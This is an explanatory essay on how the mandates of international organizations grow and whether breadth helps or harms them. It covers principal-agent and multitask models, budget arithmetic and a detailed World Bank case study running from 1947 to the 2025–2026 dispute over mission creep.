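# Mandate breadth, mission creep and the effectiveness of international organizations

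## How mandates grow and why breadth might help or harm

International organizations, such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization, are bodies that two or more states set up by agreement and equip with a permanent staff. Many began with a fairly narrow job and now do much more. States founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944 to keep exchange rates orderly and to lend to countries short of foreign currency; in recent years its staff have also worked on climate, gender and health. Critics, who are often member governments, call this mission creep and argue that an organization with too many jobs does most of them badly. Defenders reply that real problems span the responsibilities of different agencies. The dispute also bears on proposals for new institutions, including a single international body to handle every global catastrophic risk, meaning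 any risk of serious worldwide harm to humanity, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic.

### Who writes a mandate, and who pays

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that member states assign to an organization by treaty, resolution or decision. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) uses the word for each separate request or directive for action, and sometimes for the document that contains it. Officials can advise and draft, but only member states can adopt or retire a mandate.

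More than 20 intergovernmental bodies issue mandates to parts of the UN system, often with little knowledge of what the others have already requested. Nearly half of the active mandate documents that the UN examined assign the work to a specific office, which leaves the Secretary-General less room to choose whoever is best placed to do it.

Donors decide much of what an organization actually does within the mandate that resolutions give it. Some of its money comes from assessed contributions, the dues that states must pay under an agreed scale. Most is voluntary, and donors usually earmark it, which means that they tie it to a purpose, country or project of their choice. In 2023, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025), voluntary contributions made up 80 per cent of UN funding and donors earmarked 85 per cent of that, or about 68 per cent of all UN funding.

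Economists describe states as principals that delegate work to an international organization, their agent, which has its own interests and information. The organization can expand its work without any change in the legal text of its mandate. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) traces such growth to bureaucracies' authority to make rules, which lets them expand in ways their creators never intended.

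*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) points to a larger role for states. Liu used 630,500 job advertisements, posted by 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, to track what the organizations wanted their staff to do. Education has lost ground in the advertisements of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, although it has formally always been one of the agency's core subjects. Liu also studied how organizations responded as climate change and artificial intelligence rose up the world's agenda, taking the Paris climate process and the release of ChatGPT as the turning points. Organizations without an original mandate in these subjects moved into them only where their most powerful member had made the subject a priority. After Donald Trump won the 2016 US election, organizations that the United States dominates cut back on climate.

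Liu's interviews with 14 staff members suggest that senior managers made such moves without waiting for an order. Two former members of the IMF's leadership described looking for other things to do when few countries needed loans. At the Caribbean Development Bank, many member states and the staff wanted more projects with private firms, but Canada was not interested and the idea struggled. The bank's work on gender, which Canada did care about, grew.

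Job advertisements are imperfect evidence because they show planned work rather than money spent, and managers may fill them with fashionable terms. Still, neither officials seeking to expand their organizations nor governments adding tasks can easily explain the whole pattern. The Biden administration wanted international action on climate, yet in 2023 a senior US Treasury official, Jay Shambaugh, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". Liu reads complaints like this as marking the limit of what a powerful member will tolerate. They also show that "mission creep" is a judgment about which organization should do the work, usually made by someone with a stake in the answer.

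### Four conditions that the word "breadth" covers

Complaints about broad mandates tend to run together four conditions that can easily occur apart.

An organization may have many tasks that rely on largely the same resources. A vaccination agency that covers forty diseases has forty tasks if each disease counts as one, but the same nurses, refrigerators and supply contracts serve most of them.

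An organization's tasks may also differ in kind and need different professions, partners and tests of success. Mandate fragmentation is how evenly a mandate's tasks are spread across different fields, and researchers on UN peacekeeping have built an index of it. Even a few dissimilar tasks can do damage. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. This was largely due to programs that forced an agency to support and restrain the same target, which left staff less sure of their agency's priorities. Carrigan opens with the Minerals Management Service, which had only three missions before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010: collecting revenue from offshore oil, promoting its development and policing its safety. Federal agencies answer to one national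 government, so the finding applies to international bodies by analogy at best, but it is a good reason not to measure strain by counting tasks.

States can also give an organization new tasks without more money. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of the UN General Assembly's resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", a phrase the UN found to be over four times as common as in 2000. Each such order leaves slightly less money for everything else. Lawrence (2008), in *International Organisations*, thought that missions were especially prone to creep where nobody holds states to account for sharing the burden. In Lawrence's view, an organization with a bigger mission and the same means will probably fail and critics will call it ineffective, but if it gets the means, more people will question its right to use them.

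Finally, several organizations may share a task. This overlap begins with the bodies that write the mandates. Since 1990, an average of 20 subjects a year have appeared both in General Assembly resolutions and in those of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. The UN considers this useful when governments intend it, but otherwise sees it as a source of duplicate reporting. The commentator casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, denies that mandates cause the UN's duplication at all. Narrow mandates do not prevent overlap, since ten specialized agencies can work in the same field as easily as two broad ones.

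More money would cure an unfunded mandate and do nothing for a conflicting one, so it matters which condition a critic has in mind.

### How breadth could do harm

The simplest way breadth can do harm is by adding fixed costs. Each task, however small, has to fund a unit head, an expert committee and an annual report to the members. Suppose an organization has a budget of 100 and each task has a fixed cost of 2. With 5 tasks, fixed costs total 10, which leaves 90, or 18 per task. With 20 tasks, they total 40, which leaves 60, or 3 per task.

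Each task has lost five-sixths of its working money. Much of that loss comes from dividing the same budget among more tasks, since even without fixed costs the amount per task would drop from 20 to 5. The fixed costs account for the rest and for the waste, because they cut total spending on actual work from 90 to 60. In general, n tasks leave 100/n − 2 for each, which reaches zero at 50 tasks. But if the organization with 20 tasks had a budget of 400, each task would have 18 again. The harm in this example comes from adding tasks without adding money, not from breadth alone.

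Incentives are a separate matter, and here the classic treatment is by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how a principal should reward an agent who has several tasks when some results are hard to observe. The agent divides effort among the tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a private cost C(t), and the principal gains B(t). The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort and pays a wage that rises with the signals at rates α. The best contract makes the following sum as large as possible:

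B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the loss from rewarding people on unreliable measures, which grows with the noise and with the square of the reward rates. The principal cannot choose the efforts directly, so it must design the contract knowing that the agent will pick the efforts that maximize expected pay minus private cost.

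If an agent's attention is limited, and how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, the agent will shift attention to the tasks that are best rewarded. For example, rewarding an official for the number of vaccines delivered draws attention away from advising health ministries, which can't be counted. If the principal badly needs both, the best pay may be a flat salary, even though the vaccine count is accurate and the official would respond to a reward for it. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of schoolteachers, where critics fear that pay for test scores would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking.

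Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits international organizations only loosely, because few of them pay staff by results. The nearest equivalents are donors who renew grants and managers who win promotion when the numbers look good. The model is also a weaker case against broad mandates than it first appears. The difficulty it describes arises when part of the work cannot be measured, so it is absent from a set of twenty countable tasks but fully present in a single task whose quantity can be measured and whose quality cannot. The remedy they derive is to make one person responsible for each task, put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and keep strong incentives for the measurable job. An organization can do that with two departments. Two organizations would be needed only if the people at the top, whose own standing depends on countable results, denied resources to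 the department that cannot produce any.

Broad mandates can also weaken accountability. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work to impress whoever may promote or hire them next. Multiple missions weaken that motive because outsiders have to guess how much of a good result on one mission came from ability and how much from neglect of the others. The motive is weaker still when missions are what the paper calls "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing. The model implies that overseers will allow such agencies less autonomy, and that officials who specialize have stronger incentives. In an international organization, a director who misses a target in one field can point to success in another, and member states have no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

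Nobody has settled how much weight each goal should get because the principals, here the member governments, disagree. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, counted many goals, unclear weights on them, and dispersed principals with different tastes among the peculiarities of public agencies. An organization with more than 190 member states is an extreme case. Governments often need vague language to reach agreement, since each can read its own priority into the text, and they then argue over priorities in the budget and the daily work. But breadth may be a result of disagreement rather than its cause. States that cannot agree on priorities for a broad organization might not agree on them for a narrow one. The International Whaling Commission deals with one group of animals, yet whaling and anti-whaling governments have disagreed for decades about its purpose.

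Divisions within an organization also compete with each other. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), reviewed the theory that decisions emerge from divisions bargaining over territory, budgets and staff, with results that may suit the divisions better than the organization's stated goals. They added a cultural mechanism, in which divisions hire different professions, hear from different people outside, and over time come to see the organization's purpose differently. They expected this especially in expansive bodies with vague missions, politicized constituencies and many divisions accumulated over the years.

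One of Barnett and Finnemore's examples is the UN's refugee agency. Its Protection Division sees itself as the refugee's lawyer and insists that nobody go back to danger. Its regional bureaus have been readier to support a risky return if that would help a peace agreement or satisfy member states. This conflict arises even though the agency is not especially broad in subject. Both camps work on refugees, but they clash over two functions, legal protection and organized return. Barnett and Finnemore treat the link between culture and failure as probabilistic. They also offer a rival explanation, that states leave organizations to choose between bad options because the states cannot agree on better ones. A failure that looks like infighting may therefore have begun with disagreement among member states.

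### How breadth could help

The budget example so far leaves out the overhead of running an organization. Every separate body needs a head, a governing board, a headquarters and auditors. Suppose this overhead is 10 per body, and the fixed cost per task is still 2. One body with 20 tasks and a budget of 100 pays 10 in overhead and 40 in fixed task costs, which leaves 50 for work. Four bodies with 5 tasks each, sharing the same 100, pay 40 in overhead and 40 in fixed task costs, which leaves 20, so the single body has two and a half times as much to spend on work.

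A merged body stays cheaper than separate ones until the cost of running the tasks together exceeds the overhead saved. If every pair of tasks in the same body costs 0.2 a year in meetings, clearances and disputes, merging bodies with five tasks each has the following effect.

| Bodies merged into one | Overhead saved | New pairs of tasks | Cost of new pairs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
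| 3 | 20 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 250 | 50 | −10 |

The saving grows linearly with the number of bodies, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number, so merging two or three bodies saves money, merging four breaks even, and merging more than four loses money. The 0.2 is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1, the break-even point moves to eight bodies.

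The table also leaves out the need for separate bodies to coordinate when their problems are linked. A drought can ruin a harvest, drive people off their land and spread disease in the camps where they settle, so somebody has to connect the work on food, shelter and health. Doing that between organizations with separate boards and budgets may well take more effort than doing it between departments. Carrigan similarly argues that separating conflicting missions can cause coordination failures and ranking them can leave the lower-ranked goal neglected, so either remedy may do as much harm as the original conflict.

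A broad mandate also lets countries trade concessions across issues. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, developing countries accepted new rules on intellectual property partly in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods. A forum limited to patents could not have offered them that access. But package deals also bind every country to parts it dislikes. Lawrence concluded that the World Trade Organization should rely less on the single undertaking, in which every member must accept the whole deal, and let groups of willing countries go ahead on some subjects.

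The last benefit of breadth is that it can help an organization survive when demand for its main task falls. In 1948 European states set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to help run the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar reconstruction. The aid ended within a few years, and in 1961 the organization became the OECD, with a much wider economic remit and its expertise largely intact. By late 2007 demand for IMF loans had fallen so far that the IMF was planning to cut jobs, and its leaders were pushing work on trade and oil to keep it relevant. The financial crisis brought borrowers back the following year. The extra work on oil probably did not make the IMF a better crisis lender, but an IMF that members had allowed to wither would have been a worse one. An organization for rare disasters always faces this problem, because its central task may not come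 up for decades. The drawback is that expanding to survive also preserves organizations that nobody needs.

### Judging whether an organization works

Testing any of these mechanisms requires a measure of success, and there are several. Process performance is the share of assigned tasks that an organization carries out. Outcome performance is whether the work achieves its purpose, such as fewer deaths or less poverty. Intermediate results, such as a government changing a law or complying with a rule, fall between the two. Political scientists sometimes draw these levels as a pyramid, with many small tasks at the base, fewer political results in the middle and the solved problem at the top. Good work at the base should lead to success higher up, but frequently does not. A fisheries organization can collect catch data on time and monitor every fleet while fish stocks keep declining, because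 governments decide how much their boats may take.

Process measures are fair to staff and easy to gather, but an organization can score well on them while achieving little. Outcome measures capture what people care about, but they don't show whether the organization caused the outcome. They work best for an organization that acts with some independence and dominates its field, and few organizations do both. Other measures include cost-effectiveness and responsiveness to public and private stakeholders, which *Making International Organizations Work* (2018) uses.

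The choice of baseline also matters, particularly in arguments about mission creep. An organization that has branched out looks distracted when judged against its founding purpose, but may look reasonably successful, or merely short of money, when judged against its current mandate.

Donor governments also grade the organizations they fund, individually or through the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network, a group of donor states that publishes joint assessments. These ratings put very different organizations on a common scale, which makes them attractive for statistical studies of many organizations. But they draw heavily on documents, surveys and interviews, and the raters are principals with their own priorities. A government that thinks an organization should stick to its original work may well mark it down for doing anything else.

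If ratings of fifty organizations showed that the broad ones scored lower, breadth might be the reason, but so might the difficulty of their work. States tend to give broad mandates to organizations that face hard problems. Rebuilding a country after a civil war takes police, judges, election officials and road engineers, while allocating radio frequencies takes mostly people who understand radio. Suppose that breadth has no effect, that broad organizations get all the hard problems and narrow ones all the easy ones, and that any organization would succeed at 40 per cent of hard problems and 80 per cent of easy ones. The broad organizations will then succeed half as often as the narrow ones, entirely because their problems are harder.

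An organization's performance can also affect the breadth of its mandate. States give new work to organizations they trust, so a simple comparison makes broad mandates look more effective than they are. Organizations with too little to do may end up with broader mandates too, as the IMF did. Because these biases can offset each other, a correlation near zero is about as hard to interpret as a strong one.

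Better evidence comes from following one organization before and after it takes on a task, or from comparing missions of similar difficulty. The best evidence comes from cases where the tasks arrived for reasons unrelated to past performance, such as a change of US president. Liu used such changes to explain why organizations widen or narrow their work, but did not test whether they then did that work better or worse. Even a clean before-and-after comparison requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The realistic alternative to a broad organization is sometimes a specialized one with a proper budget, and sometimes no organization at all.

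## The World Bank: from reconstruction loans to poverty, climate and jobs

The World Bank has taken on new subjects in nearly every decade since the 1940s and has evaluated its finished projects since the 1970s, which gives the field about the closest thing it has to a long before-and-after record of a growing mandate. The Bank is several lenders under one president. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD, opened in 1946) borrows on financial markets and lends mainly to middle-income governments. The International Finance Corporation (IFC, 1956) invests in private companies. The International Development Association (IDA, 1960) gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest governments. Donors refill IDA's funds every three years and make requests when they do.

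### Who added what

In 1947 the Bank made its first loan, $250 million to France, to help it rebuild after the war. The Marshall Plan soon provided far more money than the Bank could offer Europe, and the Bank turned to poorer countries, where for two decades it mostly financed power stations, railways, roads and ports.

Robert McNamara, a former US defense secretary who ran the Bank from 1968 to 1981, made reducing poverty a central aim. In a 1973 speech in Nairobi, he proposed to aim lending directly at small farmers, and the Bank also moved into slums, schools, family planning and health. Annual lending grew from about $1 billion to more than $12 billion. The push for this expansion came largely from the president's office, although member governments approved the capital. McNamara's last big addition, in 1980, was structural adjustment lending, which gives a government money for its general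 budget in return for changes in economic policy. After the debt crisis of 1982, these loans became a large part of the Bank's work, with strong support from the US Treasury.

Pressure on the Bank to protect the environment came from outside. In the 1980s campaigners publicized the damage from Polonoroeste, a road and settlement scheme in the Brazilian Amazon that the Bank had helped to finance. They found allies in the US Congress, which has to approve American contributions. The Bank set up an environment department in 1987. Under a US law of 1989, the Bank's American director may not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment of them has been available well before the vote. In 1993 the Bank created the Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people who believe a project has harmed them. Members of Congress had made IDA's funding conditional on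 the panel's creation.

Work on governance was legally awkward for the Bank because its founding treaty requires it to keep out of politics and weigh only economic considerations. Around 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, argued that it could work on the quality of government where this directly affected development. James Wolfensohn, president from 1995 to 2005, then made corruption a theme across the institution. Multinational Monitor's *Programmed to Fail*, a hostile account, describes his presidency as an effort to remake the Bank's image by emphasizing poverty and playing down market reforms.

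Jim Yong Kim, president from 2012 to 2019, added "shared prosperity", meaning income growth among the poorest 40 per cent of each country's people. According to Devex, a news service on international aid, many people inside and outside the Bank preferred this to a mission confined to extreme poverty. In October 2022 the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, asked the Bank to do more about cross-border problems such as climate change and pandemics. A year later the Bank's governors endorsed the present mission, to end extreme poverty and boost shared prosperity "on a livable planet". That December its new president, Ajay Banga, promised to devote 45 per cent of annual financing to climate.

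The Bank has since shifted its emphasis to jobs and private capital. *Private Capital Mobilization and Jobs* (2026), a Development Committee paper that Bank staff prepared for its governors, estimates that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will enter the workforce over the next 10 to 15 years, but that there will be only 420 million jobs for them. Staff hope to close part of the gap by attracting institutional investors, who hold around $280 trillion.

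The purposes listed in the Bank's founding treaty have not changed. Presidents, lawyers, campaigners, Congress and finance ministers widened the Bank's work by reinterpreting a text that was loosely worded from the start.

### The case for a narrower Bank

Jessica Einhorn, a managing director of the Bank until 1998, argued in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that these additions had made it unmanageable. Her argument rests on the difference between a vision and an operational mission. Conquering global poverty is a vision, which Einhorn thought unachievable, whereas staff can use an operational mission to decide which loans to make and which to turn down. Since almost anything a government does affects poverty somehow, a bank with only the vision has no grounds for refusing a task, and its tasks accumulate. Einhorn wrote that "it strains credulity to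 portray the bank as a manageable organization", a passage Ken Ringle quoted in a 2002 article now in the Global Policy Forum's archive. Ringle added that the Bank's work by then overlapped with that of UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

Einhorn wanted the World Bank to return to the basics its founders had in mind. Five years later, according to the economists' network IDEAs, Einhorn went further and proposed to wind up the IBRD, stop lending to middle-income countries and concentrate on poorer ones with little access to private capital.

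The US Congress had already commissioned a similar plan. In November 1998 it set up an advisory commission, chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer, in the same law that gave the IMF $18 billion. The Meltzer Commission (2000) approved its report by 8 votes to 3. The majority wanted to turn the Bank into a "World Development Agency" that made grants instead of loans. It would start limiting support when a country's income reached $2,500 a head, and phase it out for any country with an income above $4,000 or an investment-grade credit rating. The regional development banks would take over most of the work in Asia and Latin America. The Bank would keep responsibility for Africa until the African Development Bank was ready, and would also finance global public goods such as research on tropical diseases. An outside auditor would check that a vaccination or a mile of road had been delivered before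 the Bank paid for it.

This plan narrows the Bank mainly by reducing the number of countries it helps and changing the form of aid. The Bank would still work on a wide range of subjects, from vaccination to roads, and would give global problems more prominence than before.

The plan also has a financial cost that its supporters tended to neglect. The IBRD earns income on its loans to middle-income countries and has transferred part of it to IDA. Without those borrowers, the Bank would depend more on donors, who keep adding to its tasks. Member governments never adopted the plan as a whole, although the US Treasury later credited the commission with advancing reform, and IDA has since given more of its aid as grants.

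Defenders of the Bank's broad mandate reply that poverty has many causes. A new school does little for a child who is ill from dirty water or can't cross a flooded river to reach it. A lender that handles schools, water and bridges can supply whichever is missing, or at least notice the gap. Breadth also gives a lender specialists to call on in an emergency. A bank that had funded only dams and railways would have had few people who knew how to run cash transfers when COVID-19 arrived. Writers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, point out that the Bank committed more than $200 billion to 110 countries between March 2020 and April 2021 in response to the pandemic, and that cash transfers with its support reached 1.1 billion people.

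Poverty has many causes, but it does not follow that one lender should address them all. Governments often borrow for roads from one institution and get advice on schools from another. The argument for combining the work depends on savings in coordination, which nobody has measured for the Bank.

The other reply is that shareholders asked for the additions. They plainly did in the case of the environment, the Inspection Panel and the "livable planet". This weakens the suggestion in the word "creep" that staff expanded the mandate on their own, but it does not show that they could do the added work.

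### What the project ratings can and cannot show

In 1992 a task force under Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice president, reported on the state of the Bank's projects. Evaluators had judged 15 per cent of completed projects unsatisfactory in 1981 and 37.5 per cent in 1991. Over the same decade the share of current projects with major problems rose from 11 to 20 per cent.

The timing fits Einhorn's argument, since the decline followed McNamara's expansion into poverty and policy reform. However, Wapenhans mainly blamed what became known as the approval culture. Staff earned much more recognition for getting new loans past the board than for making sure borrowers could carry out the projects, so they treated project appraisal as a way of selling the loan. A bank with a narrow mandate, such as financing only power stations, could suffer from the same incentives.

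The economic commentator Martin Wolf, who worked at the Bank in the 1970s, had come to a similar view. In The Globalist's *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank* (2004), he blames the Bank's failures chiefly on its commitment to lend almost regardless of what was happening in the borrowing country, and argues that McNamara made this flaw worse. The libertarian Cato Institute also claims that loan standards fell as McNamara raised the volume of lending. The Bank was therefore lending far more money in the same years that it broadened its work, and the debt crisis then damaged the economies in which many of its projects operated. The fall in ratings can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

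The later record fits the breadth explanation poorly. The share of projects rated satisfactory recovered to roughly three in four by the end of the 1990s, while Wolfensohn was adding governance and corruption to the agenda. The most recent figures are higher. In spring 2026 the Center for Global Development cited ratings by the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's internal watchdog, that put 86 per cent of IDA projects at satisfactory. If each added subject made the average project worse, ratings should have fallen.

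There are good reasons to discount these ratings. The evaluators start from a self-assessment by the Bank's staff and judge each project against objectives written by the staff and the borrower, so modest objectives make good ratings easier to get. They also do not assess the projects' combined effect, so a bank could receive excellent ratings for a hundred small, sound projects on a hundred subjects without changing any country much. The Meltzer Commission instead judged projects by whether their benefits would last, and estimated that more than half failed.

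The same group of evaluators rated only 46 per cent of IFC projects satisfactory in IDA countries and in "blend" countries, which borrow from both IDA and the IBRD. Although the IFC has the narrower job, this comparison is not evidence in favor of breadth, because private investments in very poor countries are risky and evaluators judge them partly on their commercial results. But the figure does suggest that specialization alone is not enough to produce good ratings.

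The most careful statistical study of the ratings, *Good Countries or Good Projects?* (Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay, 2013), covers more than 6,000 projects that the Bank evaluated between 1983 and 2011. Projects did better in countries with better policies and institutions, but differences between countries accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in results. The rest was between projects in the same country. Project size and the amount of supervision were both related to results, though the link with supervision is hard to interpret because troubled projects attract more of it. Warnings that staff raised during a project also predicted failure.

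Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay also found that the quality of a project's manager, measured by how well the manager's other projects had done, helped to predict the project's rating.

The study could not isolate the effect of mandate breadth, because every project in the sample came from the same bank and so had the same breadth of mandate behind it in any given year. Breadth changed only over time, together with lending volume, interest rates, presidents and evaluation methods. The findings do suggest that ratings should fall if new subjects spread good managers too thin or took supervision away from existing projects. One could test this by comparing the Bank's projects in a long-established line of work, such as roads, with those of a regional development bank during periods when the Bank was adding more subjects elsewhere. If the Bank's road projects got worse in comparison, dilution would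 be a reasonable explanation.

### Environmental reform on paper and in practice

Researchers should check that an organization has really taken on a new task before asking whether it damages the old ones. Two sets of political scientists formed opposite impressions of the Bank's environmental reforms.

Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, asked why the Bank had largely ignored environmental demands in the early 1980s and then seemed to give way. They argued that the member governments had become more united and more willing to use their control over money. Comparing the Bank's loans before and after the reforms, they found that lending with an explicit environmental purpose had grown, while the types of project most likely to do damage had declined. They concluded that states can redirect an international organization when enough of them want the same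 thing.

Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, objected that they had mistaken adopting reforms for carrying them out. The Bank had new rules, a new department and loans labelled green, but its own evaluators had reported in 2001 that environmental concerns were still not part of its ordinary lending, which accounted for nearly all the money it lent. Country managers had little reason to press the subject on governments that had not asked for it, and careful environmental review slowed the loan approvals on which careers depended. Gutner calls it "antinomic delegation" when states give an organization goals that conflict or are very hard to put into practice together. The Bank's members wanted it to lend quickly and respect borrowers' wishes, but also to protect forests that borrowers might want to clear.

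Nielson and Tierney defended their findings in a reply the same year, though the two sides were partly measuring different things. Loan categories are good evidence about whether states can change what an organization sets out to do, but Gutner's evidence is more relevant to whether the work was effective. That evidence also fits Carrigan's finding that conflicting goals caused most of the damage in US agencies.

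A list of every task the Bank has adopted overstates how much its staff have changed their work, so part of the overload that critics of mission creep describe may exist mainly on paper. But even a task that barely changes the work still requires reports and clearances.

The Bank's climate figures need similar care. In October 2026, Banga announced climate co-benefits of $96 billion for the previous year, half of it from private capital (*Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga*, 2026). Total financing had exceeded $230 billion, which implies a climate share of around two-fifths. "Co-benefits" are the part of a project's financing that staff attribute to climate aims when they approve it. If a port project includes a higher sea wall, for example, part of its financing counts. The total therefore reflects intentions at approval and is little guide to the emissions avoided or flood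 damage prevented.

### The dispute since 2025

In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, revived Einhorn's phrase, saying of the World Bank and the IMF that "mission creep has knocked these institutions off course" (Botros, 2025, *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul*). In *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Remarks before the Institute of International Finance*, he complained that the IMF spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues, and called for both institutions to return to their founding purposes. He did not propose that the US leave them. According to Devex's *US Treasury secretary: US will stay engaged with World Bank, IMF*, the speech assigned monetary policy and fiscal stability to the IMF, and growth and poverty reduction to the Bank.

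Some of this had precedent. A Center for Global Development commentary called many of the prescriptions standard for the Treasury, and American officials of both parties had long wanted the Bank to stop lending to China. The attack on climate work, however, was a reversal. In 2022 the Treasury asked the Bank to take on global problems, and by 2025 it was calling the result a distraction. *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, "Staying True" Cannot Mean Standing Still*, another piece from the center, argued in response that the institutions must keep adapting.

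Other shareholders disagreed with the United States. Down To Earth's *WB-IMF Spring meetings* reports that 19 of the Bank's 25 executive directors jointly backed its climate work, including the 45 per cent target, before the annual meetings of October 2025. Their support carried less weight than their number suggests, because directors cast votes in proportion to their countries' shares and the United States has the largest. In its governors' statement for the 2025 Annual Meetings, the UK government described the institutions as core to its model of development and climate finance. In April 2026 the ministers on the Development Committee, which advises both institutions, failed to agree on a communiqué. *US pushes World Bank climate target to the brink* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the White House kept up its pressure until the target was due to expire at the end of June. Bessent welcomed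 its expiry.

Bessent was more positive about the institutions by the April 2026 meetings, where he congratulated both of their leaders, according to Channels TV's *US Treasury Chief Backs IMF, World Bank After Criticism* (2026). On October 14, the Treasury published his *Statement from U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* (2026) for the annual meetings in Bangkok. According to a detailed account, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), he said that after "years of mission creep" the Bank was starting to refocus on poverty and growth. As evidence, he cited the jobs initiative, the end of climate finance targets and planned phase-outs of lending to China and Poland. He said the IMF was also "getting back to basics", but had to look harder at exchange rates and other government policies that distort trade, and cut lower-value work to make room for new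 priorities.

In the same statement, Bessent also asked the Bank to do more. He wanted it to lift its ban on financing gas and oil production, welcomed its plan for metals and minerals, including deep-sea mining, and announced a first American contribution to a trust fund for nuclear energy. This may be sensible work for a development bank, but nuclear power and seabed minerals are hardly closer to the loans of 1947 than solar power is, and a trust fund for a single technology is a typical way for a donor to add a task. In practice, the complaint is about which subjects the Bank should add.

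In early December 2026 Reuters reported, in *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026), that the United States had not invited the heads of the IMF and World Bank to the leaders' summit it was hosting that month. They had routinely attended since the first such summit in 2008, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026). The UN was not invited either, as Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) noted in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, and White House officials had said that they wanted a smaller gathering. Earlier in the American presidency of the G20, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, had addressed the group's finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina. The missing invitations should therefore not be read as a verdict on mission creep.

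### Reorganizing a broad bank

Banga has responded to the pressure by simplifying how the Bank works. Staff now take nine months to prepare a project, down from 19, and he has replaced the 153 measures on the Bank's scorecard with 22. The theory of fuzzy missions suggests this should help, since outsiders can judge performance more easily when they know which goals count.

The Bank still works on most of its earlier subjects. One pillar of its jobs strategy covers electricity, water, transport, digital networks, health, education and skills, another covers institutions, permits and land laws, and the third consists of guarantees and other tools to attract investors. Most of this work would be familiar to McNamara and Wolfensohn. The focus on jobs may give the Bank a clearer way to choose among these activities, but so far it looks more like a new reason for doing them.

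Mobilizing private capital gives staff a much sharper target. The Bank mobilized $112 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, up from $35 billion in 2022. The amount for low-income countries stayed at about $3 billion, so their share fell from almost 9 per cent to less than 3. Global Policy Forum Europe's *The private turn* (2026) argues that pressure to raise the total leads staff to favour large deals in richer and more stable economies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result when a principal rewards the most easily measured part of a job. Investors may also be unwilling to enter the poorest countries on acceptable terms, and Banga has promised a new strategy for small businesses there. In either case, the neglect of the poorest countries that critics describe arose during a period of sharper focus.

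Banga is also merging parts of the Bank that used to work separately. In October 2025, he told staff that divisions from the public and private arms would move into central operations from January 1 (Saldinger, 2025, *World Bank president announces restructuring in staff email*). The Independent Evaluation Group's *Setting the Stage* reports that the merger covers the global units responsible for research, sector strategies and partnerships, including units of the IFC. In principle, this could reduce the fixed cost of covering many subjects, because one team of energy specialists would replace two.

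Critics doubt that it will. The IFC serves companies and the rest of the Bank serves governments, and a company may well want a tax break or exclusive license that the government should refuse. Writers at the Center for Global Development fear that research will favor whatever helps to close deals. Their colleagues also report that the Bank planned to stop hiring short-term consultants, who make up a quarter of its workforce, and that only 40 per cent of staff in a recent internal survey saw a culture of openness and trust. They admit that some of their other complaints rest on rumor. In October 2026 the center's *The World Bank is Ripping Itself Apart* still found little evidence of a considered rationale.

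Kim's 2014 reorganization of the staff is a discouraging precedent. It replaced a structure built around six regions with 13 global practices and five themes. According to Devex's *World Bank reforms found ineffective*, the Bank's own evaluators concluded in 2019 that the new model put its service to clients at risk. The Bank covered much the same subjects before and after, so performance suffered from how managers grouped the work.

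The Bank's administrative budget also shrank, from $5.4 billion to $5.3 billion in the 2026 fiscal year according to the writers at the center, while governments were asking it to support Ukraine, help rebuild Gaza and respond to a fuel and fertilizer shock. If project ratings fall over the next few years, critics could blame the breadth of its mandate, the reorganization or the budget, and the ratings alone will not show which explanation is right.

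### Rival versions of the core mission

Nearly everyone who criticizes the Bank wants it to go back to its core mission. They mean different things by it.

| Critic | What the Bank is for | What it should give up |
|---|---|---|
| Einhorn | A manageable job, by 2006 chiefly in countries with little access to private capital | The vision of conquering poverty; lending to middle-income countries |
| Meltzer Commission | Grants to the poorest countries, and global public goods | Loans; countries that can borrow on markets; most work in Asia and Latin America |
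| Bessent | Growth, poverty reduction and jobs, with gas, nuclear power and minerals | Climate targets; lending to China and other better-off borrowers |
| Global Policy Forum Europe | Poverty and inequality, in places that commercial banks do not serve | The pursuit of private capital |

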